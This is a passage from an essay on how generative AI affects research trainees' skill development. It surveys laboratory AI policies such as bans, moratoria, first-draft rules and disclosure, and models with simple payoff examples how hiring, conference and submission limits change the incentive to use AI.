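A trainee can know all this and still reasonably let AI do the work. Suppose Ana is competing for another post, which she values at 100, and must finish a paper before she applies. If an agent does the analysis, she finishes in time and has a 50% chance of getting the post. If she learns to do it herself, she misses the deadline and has a 35% chance. She values the skill at another 20, but only if she gets the post, because otherwise she will leave research.

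She uses the agent because it gives her an expected 50, while learning the skill gives her 35% of 120, or 42. Without the deadline, learning the skill would not reduce her chance of getting the post and would give her an expected 60. She values the skill equally in both cases. Under the deadline, she would do better to learn the skill only if she valued it at more than about 43.

She could plan to learn the analysis after submitting the paper. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this kind of choice as borrowing. People build up debt when they use AI for work they could not reproduce, check or correct alone, and they repay it by practising, for example by deriving a result by hand. Using AI as a tutor adds no debt as long as they still do the reasoning.

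Using AI for work a trainee hasn't yet learned to do makes sense if she will have time to learn it later. A first-year doctoral student may have that time, but a postdoc on a short contract often goes straight from one deadline to the next. Nobody reminds her to catch up either, because a committee sees the paper but not whether she could redo the analysis herself.

Ana's supervisor may also prefer speed. One researcher surveyed by Trinkenreich and colleagues expected academics to need less help from students, because teaching a student to do a task and inspect the output would take much longer than doing it themselves with AI. A supervisor with a grant report due has the same reason as Ana to use the agent, and loses even less by it, because only the student misses out on learning the skill.

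### From students and programmers to doctoral training

None of the main experiments involved doctoral students working on their own research, and nobody seems to have published one that did. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of doctoral researchers' views on which tasks AI should do, had to rely on experiments with other learners when discussing how doctoral students build skills. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) cites evidence that students often accept AI output with little checking, even in areas they know well, but calls graduate students' empirical research underexplored. In November 2026, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* noted that no study had traced which practices prevent the loss of understanding outside the classroom.

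In the experiment closest to professional training, patent lawyers worked with an AI drafting assistant. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers then did better without it than they had before, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft. If research is similar, a professor's good experience with AI is a poor guide to how it will affect her students.

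The trial with the Trio library probably applies best to trainees, because many of them have to learn an unfamiliar library or statistical method to finish a project. It may understate the harm. The programmers had to explain to a chatbot what they wanted, which made some of them reread the instructions and think. A coding agent requires much less input from its user, and Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn less with one.

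Doctoral training also has protections that these experiments lacked. A student may use the same method for years, and a supervisor or examiner can ask her to explain it. She has usually chosen her subject and wants to understand it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025, suggests that strong motivation may help. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace their practice generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for major international contests.

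That is only mildly reassuring for doctoral students. The contests forbid AI, so they may have filtered out people who had used it to avoid learning. Universities also select doctoral students, but increasingly on work that applicants could have done with AI.

The longest experiments lasted weeks, while a doctorate takes years, and no quiz measures whether someone can choose a good research question. Records of AI use cover far more people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they are much better at showing how people use existing skills than whether newcomers are acquiring any. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale. The experiments are fairly consistent about single unfamiliar tasks, though. A trainee who lets AI do such a task and never goes back to understand it will probably not learn how to do it.

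## Laboratory bans, moratoria and partial limits

Trainees seldom control the deadlines that make AI tempting, but their supervisors control some of them and can also decide which uses of AI a laboratory allows. Universities have left much of that decision to supervisors. Connolly and Rose (2026), in *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses*, found that only 18 of Harvard College's 50 undergraduate programmes had a department-wide limit on AI in final-year theses. Six programmes banned it at every stage, and ten allowed it for research or data analysis but not for writing. Another 17 left the question to students and their advisers, and 14 were still working on a policy. The University of Maryland's psychology department lets each adviser write a laboratory policy and provides checklists for discussing it with students (UMD Department of Psychology, 2026).

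Supervisors limit AI use in several ways. A ban forbids a use of AI indefinitely, while a moratorium halts it until a set time or until some condition is met. Under a first-draft rule, a person must write the first version of a text before any AI edits it. Some laboratories give permission by career stage, so a postdoc may use AI for work that a new student has to do unaided. Others require only disclosure. Many policies combine these limits, and most are stricter about writing than about code.

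### Bans on AI writing

In August 2026 the biologist Colin Carlson announced that his laboratory had agreed on a blanket ban on using generative AI for writing. He explained why in The Carlson Lab's *The only reason you’ll ever need not to write with AI*. Over the previous year, members had read research and news about AI, traded experiences in an online channel and held several "long and grueling" meetings. They knew that many students found AI helpful for expressing ideas they had already formed, and Carlson understood why non-native speakers used it, but he decided that a ban was better because of the risk of a plagiarism accusation.

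An LLM sometimes reproduces wording from the papers it summarises, and its user can't search the training data for overlaps. People also disagree about how much similarity counts as plagiarism, and some accusers act in bad faith. Carlson's main example was Claudine Gay, who resigned as president of Harvard in 2024 after accusations about her dissertation and papers. He thought some of the disputed passages looked serious, while others reflected the usual constraints of academic writing. He also thought that women and people of colour ran a greater risk of such attacks. He wants to be able to say without reservation, if asked in 20 years, that every sentence he published was his own.

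Gay wrote her dissertation in the 1990s, long before LLMs, so her case also shows how little a ban can protect anyone. A researcher who has never used AI can honestly say so, but she still has to convince people, and a folder of dated drafts would help her more than a laboratory rule. The argument is also much stronger against using a model to summarise the literature than against using it to correct a plural, which is unlikely to introduce somebody else's idea.

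Co-authors are another difficulty, because Carlson can't vouch for paragraphs written in another laboratory. He has found that very few researchers discuss AI thoroughly before they collaborate. The HLT Lab, which works on language technology, tells students to raise the subject early with outside collaborators. If a collaborator disagrees with the laboratory's guidelines, the student must check with the head of the laboratory, who would rather pause a manuscript than discover a problem later.

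A ban relieves some pressure inside a laboratory. If everyone keeps to it, nobody has to wonder whether a colleague's quick draft came from a chatbot, and a student who feels like an imposter can see that other people's first attempts are clumsy too. But a ban doesn't reduce the number of papers that members need. Members of the ACORN Lab at the University of Connecticut try to address that pressure too. They have committed to writing their papers, conference abstracts and grant applications without AI, using it as little as possible for other work, and accepting a slower pace so that people have time to learn. A supervisor who sincerely accepts that pace stops adding to the pressure on her lab's members, but hiring committees elsewhere haven't agreed to do the same.

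The CUBE lab at the University at Buffalo has opted out of AI for a wider range of work. Under its *genai policy* (2026), members do not use AI for writing, brainstorming, developing methods or anything else that requires careful thought. They also promise to disclose any use of AI in a message, because they believe it can damage their relationships with each other. They will use it for mundane tasks such as debugging, formatting a paper, making plots and finding papers to read.

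The members call these exceptions a slippery slope, and some do look doubtful. Members may use AI for debugging, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers. They may also ask AI whether their data violate the assumptions of a statistical model, which is not a mundane question for someone still learning statistics.

A supervisor can also set limits for other people's students. The ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich was about to chair a doctoral defence in 2025 when she learned that the student had written part of the thesis with AI. The student had disclosed this in one sentence of the preface, and Wolkovich would have missed it if the outside examiner had not flagged entire paragraphs. The defence was about 16 hours away, so she went ahead. She decided to chair future defences only if the student states that they used no generative AI to write the thesis. She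 will join a supervisory committee only if the student agrees to avoid AI for writing or to use it in limited ways that they define beforehand.

Her conditions are meant to spare her from spending time correcting a machine's prose. They do not relieve any of the pressures on the student, who must still finish the thesis on time, perhaps under a supervisor who would be happy for AI to edit it.

### Moratoria and personal pauses

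Few laboratories seem to call their own rule a moratorium. One example comes from Mastodon, where @ngaylinn@tech.lgbt (2026) wrote on April 10, 2026, that the head of the laboratory had "put a moratorium on gen AI for now". The member, a fluent writer and programmer, found it easy to boycott LLMs but saw colleagues struggling with the temptation to use them. The member attributed this struggle to feelings of inadequacy and listed "publish or perish", English as a second language, imposter feelings about coding, job prospects and the fear of missing out.

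The post did not mention when the halt had begun, what it covered, whether it had exceptions or what would end it. In another post that day, @ngaylinn@tech.lgbt wrote that the group was struggling with the subject "without much consensus". Three days later the head of the laboratory was still waiting for a policy to emerge from the group's discussions. The halt had at least given members time to argue about AI use before it became a habit.

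A pause is most useful before such habits become the norm, which can happen quickly. @ngaylinn@tech.lgbt joined two groups that had no interest in LLMs, and within a year only one had become excited about them. The head of the neuroscience laboratory who wrote in The Transmitter warned that whatever researchers quietly start doing will soon be the norm.

A halt "for now" can turn into a permanent ban, or lapse without anyone deciding to end it. A review date helps to prevent both. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026) describes a department that forbids students to have AI write any part of a thesis, but approved the rule on condition that it review the question the following year. This is closer to a true moratorium than many rules that are merely called provisional. A laboratory could also tie the end of a halt to training, for example by barring each new student from drafting with AI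 until they have finished one paper without it.

A moratorium temporarily relieves members of the fear of falling behind their labmates. How much it disadvantages them outside the laboratory depends on how much time they have. A first-year doctoral student can make up for three slower months, but a postdoc whose contract ends in six months may not be able to.

Individuals can also take a break without asking permission. The data scientist who wrote *AI Dry July* announced on June 1 that they would avoid generative AI for reading, writing and most coding throughout July 2026. They made an exception for some coding problems because the website where they used to ask about them was dying, and accepted that they could not avoid AI summaries in web searches. They ruled out June because they were teaching workshops on using AI to review literature.

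Unlike the laboratory's pause, this one had a clear start, scope and end. It could show its author how dependent they had become, but not change what anyone else did. Some people go further and stop indefinitely. In *My stance on generative models*, Li (2026) told colleagues at the University of California, San Diego that he had been more productive and had more research ideas than ever since he stopped using language models. He may be right, but programmers have badly misjudged how much time AI saved them, and he could as easily misjudge the benefits of giving it up.

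### First drafts by people

The computer scientist John Hewitt works with AI agents and expects his students at Columbia University to use them for coding, but his *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires a person to write the first draft of all prose, from papers to messages on the group's chat. Hewitt believes that writing clarifies a person's understanding, and that people stay too close to an AI draft even when they edit it heavily.

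Hewitt gives mathematics as an example. He often notices a detail he had been glossing over only when he writes out the equations. A student who does this may find that her program calculates something different from what she has written, which reveals either a bug or a misunderstanding. If a model produces the equations from code that another model wrote, the equations will probably match the code, and nobody will ask whether they describe the experiment she meant to run.

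Hewitt also requires members to be ready for the "first follow-up". They must be able to answer a labmate's first reasonable question about their work without consulting an AI assistant. They don't need to know everything; Hewitt doesn't know when Python clears unused data from memory while his models run, and he doesn't expect his students to know either. But if a student reports that her agent found and fixed a bug, and calls it unimportant without understanding it, Hewitt can't tell whether to distrust last month's results, so she has to find out. New students get time to learn which questions to expect.

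The rule about follow-up questions is easier to enforce than the rule about drafts, because anyone in a meeting can ask a question and hear whether the speaker knows the answer. Nobody can be sure who wrote the first draft of a finished paragraph just by reading it.

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, bars AI-written text from his group's papers, at least for now, according to *My lab's AI policies and norms* (Babies Learning Language, 2026). He also requires an AI agent to review each paper before members submit it. He reads each paper first, often several times, and is embarrassed by how much the agents catch that he missed. Members must consider the agents' suggestions but don't have to accept them all. Every paper also includes a statement about AI use, even if the authors used none.

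Frank's combination addresses one of the better objections to refusing AI, which is that researchers who refuse it may publish errors it would have found. His students still form their own arguments, and an agent checks their papers for errors. They may lose a little independence if the agent's comments push every paper towards the same cautious phrasing, but they write the changes themselves.

Sepehr Assadi, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has extended the same principle to proofs because AI now supplies some of the main ideas in his field. His *AI Policy* (Assadi, 2026) requires members of his group to write up results from scratch, without looking at the AI's output. They should be able to reproduce the whole argument even if every chat were deleted. Until they can, the group treats an AI-generated idea as unverified, even if a proof checker has accepted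 it.

Assadi also asks his students not to hand over routine calculations to AI. He thinks working out an obvious step by hand wastes time nine times out of ten, but that the tenth time reveals a difficulty that makes the other nine worthwhile. He pays for his students' subscriptions to the best models, so they avoid a cost that worried many young mathematicians. He reserves the right to drop the policy later.

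All these rules protect trainees' understanding and their sense that the work is their own. Much of the pressure to publish remains, because rivals who use a chatbot to draft their introductions still save hours of writing. However, students in Hewitt's group can recover some of that time by using agents for code, which makes his rule easier to follow than a ban on all AI use.

### Why code usually gets more freedom

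Wolkovich excluded code from her conditions because people usually don't ask her to review it line by line and it can be tested in ways that prose can't. Hewitt thinks that some of the programming skills he loves may become less necessary, but that clear thinking and communication will always be needed. Readers also tend to assume that a paper's sentences are its author's own words, while few care who wrote the code for a graph.

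Testing is the best of these reasons, but it may not show whether a method suits the data. In *You need to make AI guidelines for your lab*, Blekhman (2026) describes a trainee who asks AI to find out which bacteria differ between two groups of samples. The code runs and the figures look professional, but she may still not know whether the method works for data that record each bacterium's share of a sample instead of its absolute number.

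Suppose a sample contains 100 cells each of bacteria A and B. If A doubles to 200 while B stays at 100, B's share falls from 50% to 33%, and an analysis that treats shares as cell counts will report that B declined. The program's arithmetic is correct, so any test of it will pass. Only someone who understands this kind of data will notice that the conclusion is false.

Some laboratories restrict AI for code as well as prose. In *Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI*, Schuck (2026) tells members of his neuroscience group in Hamburg that basic programming teaches them to break a problem into parts, and that the thinking often happens while they build a model themselves. He lets them use AI for routine jobs, such as writing scripts that submit calculations to a computing cluster. Separating tasks by how much thought they require seems better than separating prose from code. A methods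 paragraph that repeats microscope settings takes less thought than a statistical model, but a strict writing ban forbids AI for the paragraph, while many policies allow it for the model.

### Permission by career stage

JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees* (2025) lets members of a group at the University of Colorado use AI more freely as they gain experience. In their first three years, trainees should build their core skills without it and ask colleagues before they ask a chatbot. Advanced students and postdocs may use it for tasks they have mastered. Trainees should avoid AI for any coding task they have done fewer than five to ten times alone, and for any writing task they have done fewer than ten to twenty times. They must tell the head of the laboratory within a week if they use it for research. (The group compiled these guidelines with an LLM.)

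The thresholds affect code and prose differently. A student can draw ten similar graphs in a month, but she may write only three or four papers during her doctorate. If each paper counts as one task, she will graduate before she reaches the threshold for writing papers. The guidelines also advise against AI first drafts at any stage, though they allow her to use AI to polish the grammar of text she has already written.

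Blekhman prefers to judge competence directly, by whether a trainee can do the task, explain her reasoning and catch her own errors. This is fairer to a professional programmer who starts a doctorate in biology, since she may be an expert in code and a beginner in genetics. He took the idea from Arjun Krishnan, who argues for "expertise before augmentation" because it is difficult to check work that one could not have done. But trainees have to assess themselves, so those with imposter feelings may never think they qualify, and overconfident ones may decide too early that they do.

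Rules that permit generative AI by career stage give researchers more help as they approach the job market, when they most need publications. They also keep newcomers out of a race to publish that they would be unwise to join. However, a student may spend a month on an analysis while a postdoc in the same laboratory finishes a similar one in a day. Unless the supervisor explains that she expects the student to work more slowly, the rule may add to the student's feeling of being less able than everyone else.

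### Disclosure alone

Some supervisors let their students decide whether to use AI and ask only that they disclose it. Rivera (2026), in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, requires his mathematics students at Purdue University to disclose whether and how they use AI, either at meetings or in anything they send him. He strongly recommends that they limit their use while they develop their skills, and warns that he will question them about every claim until he is satisfied that they understand it.

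Other groups specify what to record. SS Lab's *Laboratory Policy on the Use of Generative AI* requires members to note in their progress reports the tool, its purpose and how much of its output they adopted. Gureckis Lab's *Lab AI Policy* (2026) requires a short statement on AI use in internal reports, preprints and grant documents. If AI helped to produce an experiment's materials or analysis, authors must describe this in the methods section. CAIDS's *AI Policy* is much stricter, requiring members to submit a written proposal and discuss it in person with the head of the laboratory before they use AI at all.

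Disclosure mainly relieves the strain of hiding AI use, and it lets new students see how their colleagues really work. The Transmitter reports that the biggest effect of making a policy at one laboratory was that members began to discuss their AI use openly. The head of the laboratory could then tell which results needed more scrutiny before anyone relied on them. This is the impression of one supervisor, who had reason to hope that the policy had worked.

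It does not reduce competition and may add to it. If five people announce each week how much an agent has done for them, a sixth who would rather work slowly may feel she has to use one too. Students must also trust that an honest answer won't count against them. Rivera's students know that he would prefer them to use AI sparingly, so those who depend on it most have the strongest reason to understate their use.

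### Help for non-native speakers

A ban on writing with AI takes away cheap language help, and laboratories differ in what they offer instead. Carlson acknowledged that non-native speakers had good reasons to use AI, but described no exception for them. Members of the ACORN Lab comment on each other's writing. Wolkovich edits her students' English.

On other committees, she lets students use AI to correct grammar if they write a document of one to three pages showing how they use it for editing, with examples of what would count as plagiarism, and find a way to record every change. A student who can do this probably understands the difference between correcting grammar and rewriting. The student also has more paperwork than a native speaker, who may not need the exception.

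The department described by News For Wombats lets students use a tool that suggests corrections within a sentence, as long as they can accept or reject each one, but they may not paste in a whole section and receive a corrected version. Assadi similarly lets AI comment on a paper but doesn't give it permission to alter the file.

Both arrangements reduce the risk that a model will change a conclusion while correcting the English. An author who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 corrections needs 100 minutes to review them, which seems reasonable for a paper she has worked on for a year. She may still accept a bad suggestion if her English is too weak to judge it.

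First-draft rules allow this kind of polishing but do not help with the draft itself, which takes non-native speakers much longer. Hewitt does not specify which language a first draft must be in. If the draft is meant to make the student think, one in Korean should work as well as one in English, and she could then use AI to translate it. Members of Frank's group could not do this for a paper, because they have to write all the words that appear in print.

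### A supervisor's power and a student's consent

Several groups reached their rules through discussion. Blekhman held a journal club, a meeting where everyone reads the same papers, and then drafted his guidelines. He found the conversation itself valuable because it revealed what people had assumed about each other. Members who help make a rule are also more likely to understand its purpose.

But the person leading such a discussion usually writes the students' references and decides which projects they work on. A doctoral student who relies on AI to write in English may keep quiet if her supervisor has just called this plagiarism, and the group will record the agreement as unanimous. An anonymous vote before the supervisor gives an opinion would be better evidence of consent.

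Supervisors can also use too little of their power. @abucci@buc.ci (2026), who discussed the moratorium with the laboratory's member, complained that senior academics often blame their juniors for using AI. He or she argued that they could instead resist their universities' push for it and help students find jobs by contacting colleagues, so that the students had less to fear. The member agreed, and thought that letting a policy emerge from discussion could become "an abdication of responsibility" if a supervisor took it too far. In the member's view, the laboratory's supervisor tended to confuse giving students autonomy with never giving them strong guidance. The group had also never written down its values, so members had no agreed standard for judging AI.

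Members of the Dutton Lab (2026) at the University of Florida must acknowledge its AI policy when they join and once a year afterwards. An applicant who dislikes the policy can go elsewhere, but a fourth-year student can't easily leave over a new rule, so her yearly acknowledgement is weak evidence that she agrees with it. Supervisors could reduce this problem by applying a new ban only to projects that have not started.

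The ACORN Lab promises never to require anybody to use AI. This promise would have helped the young mathematicians whose advisers pushed them to use it. The lab doesn't similarly protect members who want to use AI for writing, and no laboratory can do so while banning that use.

### One laboratory among many rivals

A laboratory's ban on AI can benefit researchers who compete only with each other. Ana and Ben are competing for a post worth 100, and each loses 10 in skill by using AI. If they work in the same laboratory and have no other rivals, a ban that both obey gives each an average of 50, compared with 40 if both use AI. Some competitions are like this, such as the one among a laboratory's students when it may nominate only one of them for a fellowship.

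Most jobs also attract outsiders. Suppose Carla and Dev, whose laboratories have no ban, also apply, and both use AI. In the original example, a lone user had an 80% chance and the abstainer had 20%, a ratio of four to one. If the same ratio holds among four candidates, Ana and Ben each have a 10% chance under the ban, while Carla and Dev each have 40%. The table gives Ana's payoff in this case and in one where a user's chance is only twice an abstainer's.

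| | AI makes a user 4 times as likely to win | AI makes a user twice as likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| **All four use AI** | 15 | 15 |
| **Only Ana abstains** | 8 | 14 |
| **Ana and Ben both obey the ban** | 10 | 17 |
| **Ana secretly breaks the ban** | 21 | 19 |

When AI gives a large advantage, the ban leaves Ana with a payoff of 10, compared with 15 if everyone used AI. The ban helps her only compared with abstaining alone, because it removes Ben's advantage over her. With a hundred applicants instead of four, that benefit would almost disappear.

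When AI gives a smaller advantage, the ban is worthwhile. Ana would not abstain alone, because she gets 14 by abstaining and 15 by using AI. If Ben abstains too, they get 17 each, even though Carla and Dev carry on as before. The ban stops being worthwhile when AI makes a user more than about 2.3 times as likely to win as an abstainer. The modest gains in output that researchers measured up to mid-2024 suggest that a ban on AI writing was probably worthwhile then in most fields. It is much less clear that a ban on all AI use is worthwhile for a mathematician now.

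The calculations don't include the help a good supervisor can give. Extra months of funding, or a reference that explains what a student can do without AI, might raise her chances by more than the ban lowers them.

### Enforcement and evasion

Ana's best result in both columns comes from breaking the ban while Ben obeys it, and supervisors know they could seldom prove a breach. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* describes a faculty meeting about whether to ban AI from dissertations, even though nobody could technically enforce a ban. Wolkovich accepts that she can never know whether students follow her conditions, just as she could not always detect plagiarism before there was software for it, but she can still make clear that she regards a breach as misconduct.

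On Mastodon, @abucci@buc.ci rejected the claim that a ban is unenforceable, pointing out that nobody smokes a pipe inside university buildings any more and that universities punish professors for misreporting expenses. But these violations are easier to detect than chatbot use, because people notice smoke and expenses leave receipts. If a student asks a chatbot to write a paragraph at home, on her own account, her supervisor has nothing to inspect.

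A teacher commenting on Wolkovich's post reported that their group had prohibited generative AI and "nobody cared". Five of the eight students in a seminar then failed for unauthorised use, and a sixth had committed a minor breach. Their texts contained invented sources and statements attributed to the wrong people. The group has since begun to write guidelines on appropriate use. A supervisor may know seminar students less well than her own doctoral students, and the teacher caught these students through errors that better models make less often. Another commenter predicted that rules like Wolkovich's would lead students to lie, and thought lying would be justified if they had only used AI to fix their grammar.

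The temptation to break a ban depends on how much AI helps. Suppose that anyone caught loses all chance of the post. If AI makes a user four times as likely to win, Ana gains by cheating unless her chance of being caught is above 35%. If it makes her only twice as likely to win, a 7% chance of being caught is enough to deter her. A ban is therefore hardest to enforce in the fields where AI helps most.

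Many supervisors have decided not to enforce their rules. *A usage guide for AI in a (my) research group* (Chatziioannou, 2026) offers general guidance and explicitly avoids strict rules with consequences. Blekhman recommends an advisory tone, and Schuck describes most of his policy as guidelines. This approach makes it easier for a student to admit that she has relied on AI too much, but it also gives a student under severe pressure little reason to limit her use.

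Supervisors who don't want to rely on trust alone can ask for evidence that students produce anyway. Assadi's students keep all their prompts and the responses, along with summaries of what their agents did. A student could leave an embarrassing chat out of the log, but she would still have to present the argument from her own notes. Regular drafts help in a similar way with prose, because a supervisor who has seen a paper develop from a rough outline has less need to ask where it came from.

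None of these laboratories has published data on how its rule affected members' skills, output or careers. Experiments on learning give some support to making trainees attempt a task before AI helps, but they did not test a laboratory policy over several years. Comparing laboratories with and without bans would not isolate the effect of a ban, because a supervisor who spends a year discussing AI with her students probably also trains them carefully in other ways. A fairer test would be to recruit supervisors willing to adopt a first-draft rule, randomly assign them to start this year or two years later, and compare how well their students write without AI before the second group starts.

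## Changing what hiring, conferences and funders reward

A supervisor can encourage her students to publish less, but she can't make other universities hire them. Many researchers therefore argue that the pressure to use AI comes from what committees reward, and that only those committees can relieve it. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) described a prisoner's dilemma among mathematicians that "can only be resolved by changing the incentives".

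Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, used AI to solve an open problem about queues. Harlev and an adviser then spent three weeks refining the proof until its main ideas were clear, and partway through Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first. Mathematics rewards the first person to solve a problem and gives little credit for a clear explanation, so Harlev was risking credit for the result in return for little. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg raises a similar worry about the combination of powerful AI tools and the way mathematicians judge each other.

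This view explains two of the four pressures well, publish or perish and competition, but it explains the other two less well. Even if committees stopped counting papers, a non-native speaker would still need longer to write one, and a student with imposter feelings might still prefer asking a chatbot to asking a colleague.

### A limit on the papers that count

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theoretical computer scientists for hiring in their field. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

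Some European hiring committees already ask each applicant to attach three papers and then read them, according to Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. The German and Dutch research funders, DFG and NWO, also judge applicants' records on a few attached publications, and the European Research Council considers up to ten. An applicant who expects to be judged on three papers has no reason to write another unless it will be better than her third-best so far.

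Such a limit could free Ana and Ben from the pressure to use AI. They are competing for a post worth 100, and each would lose skill worth 10 by using AI. Suppose that if only one of them uses it, the limit cuts that person's chance of getting the post from 80% to 55%, leaving the other with 45%.

| | Ben does not use AI | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana does not use AI** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 45, Ben 45 |
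| **Ana uses AI** | Ana 45, Ben 45 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |

Ana now does better by abstaining, no matter what Ben does, and the same is true of Ben, so neither has to trust the other or obey a ban.

This depends on the invented numbers, since using AI is still the better choice if a lone user's chance stays above 60%. If a weaker limit cut the chance only to 65%, for example, Ana would get 55 by using AI and 50 by abstaining. Nobody has measured how much a three-paper limit reduces the advantage of using AI.

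Limiting how many papers applicants can show doesn't remove the whole advantage of writing more, because applicants choose which ones. Suppose the limit is three, and each paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If Ana writes four papers, her best three will average 60. If Ben writes eight with AI, his best three will average about 78. But if working fast lowers the quality of all his papers by a quarter, his best three will average only 58. A limit therefore discourages haste most where hasty papers are noticeably worse.

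The limit's effect also depends on how many employers adopt it. Suppose Ana and Ben's post could be at any of ten departments, and they have to decide whether to use AI before they know which. If eight departments adopt the limit and two count everything, a lone user's average chance is exactly 60%, and Ana has no reason to prefer either choice. She does better by abstaining only if at least nine departments adopt the limit.

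Every hiring committee that Huiberts sat on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. She has a stable job and publishes about one paper a year, which shows that publishing at that rate can succeed but not how often it fails. Harlev wants departments to change their job advertisements immediately instead of waiting for agreement across the field. The first few departments to change may hire better people, but they can't relieve much of the pressure on trainees who also apply elsewhere.

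The theorists' proposal would be fairer to some trainees than to others. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 can show all their papers from before July 2026, while a student who started in 2025 may have none from that period.

### STOC 2027

Conferences can change what earns researchers a line on their CVs. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes experimental rules for 2027, which a committee of 99 researchers adopted by vote. The committee feared a flood of mediocre papers, and talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

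Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. The committee hopes this will discourage unfinished drafts. Because submissions are public, reviewers can also give a paper to an LLM without breaching confidentiality. Each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs, but the committee expects them to disclose it.

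STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In early November 2026, its public list showed 1,665. The number under review may have fallen since then, because any paper without a video by November 16 counted as withdrawn.

There might have been even more submissions without the new rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but they are a poor comparison because their deadlines came earlier in a year when AI was improving quickly. A limit of five also doesn't restrict people who submit one or two papers each. If 400 newcomers each wrote two papers alone, they would double the old total while staying well under the limit.

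The rules on presentation may change researchers' incentives more. According to STOC's call for papers, the committee will give substantial weight to clear exposition and may reject an opaque paper without a full review. Under these rules, Harlev's three weeks of rewriting would have improved the paper's chances of acceptance.

FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is surveying researchers about how it should change. The invitation appeared on Aaronson's blog on December 4, above an essay by a Princeton colleague. Braverman (2026) objected in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that researchers keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, when they could decide what they want to happen.

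### Limits on submissions and applications

Other conferences and journals have limited how much each person can submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, set a high limit for everybody and a much lower one for newcomers. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) covers major conferences on language technology. JPART (2026), a journal of public administration, is trying a limit for a year. Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (2026) describes the strictest rule, at the philosophy journal *Mind*.

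| Venue | Limit per author | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **CVPR** | 25 papers, but only one without a qualified reviewer among its authors | 2027 conference (the limit of 25 began earlier) |
| **ICLR** | 20 papers, but only one without a qualified reviewer among its authors | 2027 conference |
| **ACL Rolling Review** | 20 papers per reviewing cycle, at most five as first author | From October 2026 |
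| ***Mind*** | One paper in 12 months as corresponding author | In force by March 2026 |
| **JPART** | Three papers a year, or two if the editors reject both without review | From July 2026, with one extra paper allowed that year |

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced annual submission quotas in June 2026. Preprint servers have begun to restrict submissions too. In November 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles unless they had already passed peer review, a decision Fortnow (2025) considered a shame. A year later arXiv limited the number of papers per account.

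The high limits affect very few people. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. The conference still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026, according to STOC. JPART's much lower limit may have more effect. The journal received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. It will review the policy in June 2027.

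Many of the extra papers come from newcomers. About 38% of the roughly 17,000 papers that ACL Rolling Review received in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Most of these authors had submitted only one paper, so a limit on papers per author would not have kept them out. Each paper must now come with a qualified person who will review other submissions, and papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. This directly addresses the shortage of reviewers, but a student with no contacts in the field may depend on the lottery.

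Submission limits can also hurt trainees through their co-authors. JPART counts a manuscript against everyone listed on it, so a professor who has already submitted three that year can't submit a fourth with her student. ICLR set its limit as high as 20 partly because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisor expects to co-author. ICLR also admits that its rule for newcomers could tempt qualified reviewers to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on.

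Conferences that limit submissions per author can reduce the number of papers rejected under the limit by choosing carefully which ones to reject. Suppose that two professors are each one paper over the limit and have written one paper together. Rejecting that paper brings both within the limit, while rejecting a different paper for each of them means two rejections. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) used 11 years of ICLR submissions to test a method that looks for such overlaps. The method avoided up to 19% of the rejections that a submission limit would otherwise have caused.

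Journals without a limit may end up rationing reviews anyway. Turner (2026) reported in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* that a journal had turned down his team's paper because there were too many submissions and too few reviewers. With a published limit, authors at least know in advance what they can submit.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each lead scientist, starting that September. It was concerned that AI made it easy to apply in bulk. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) concerns a different limit, on how many research grants a scientist can hold at once. A limit on grants held would do more to change which applications are worth writing, because a scientist who already held the maximum would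 gain nothing from having AI draft another. Under the six-application limit, scientists still have a reason to use AI for all six.

A limit on the number of papers a hiring committee counts would help Ana more than any of these rules. If ten journals each allowed her three submissions a year, she could still submit 30 papers, and a committee could still compare her total with Ben's. Submission limits mainly protect reviewers. They reduce the pressure on trainees only if so many venues adopt them that writing more papers stops being useful.

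### Tests of understanding

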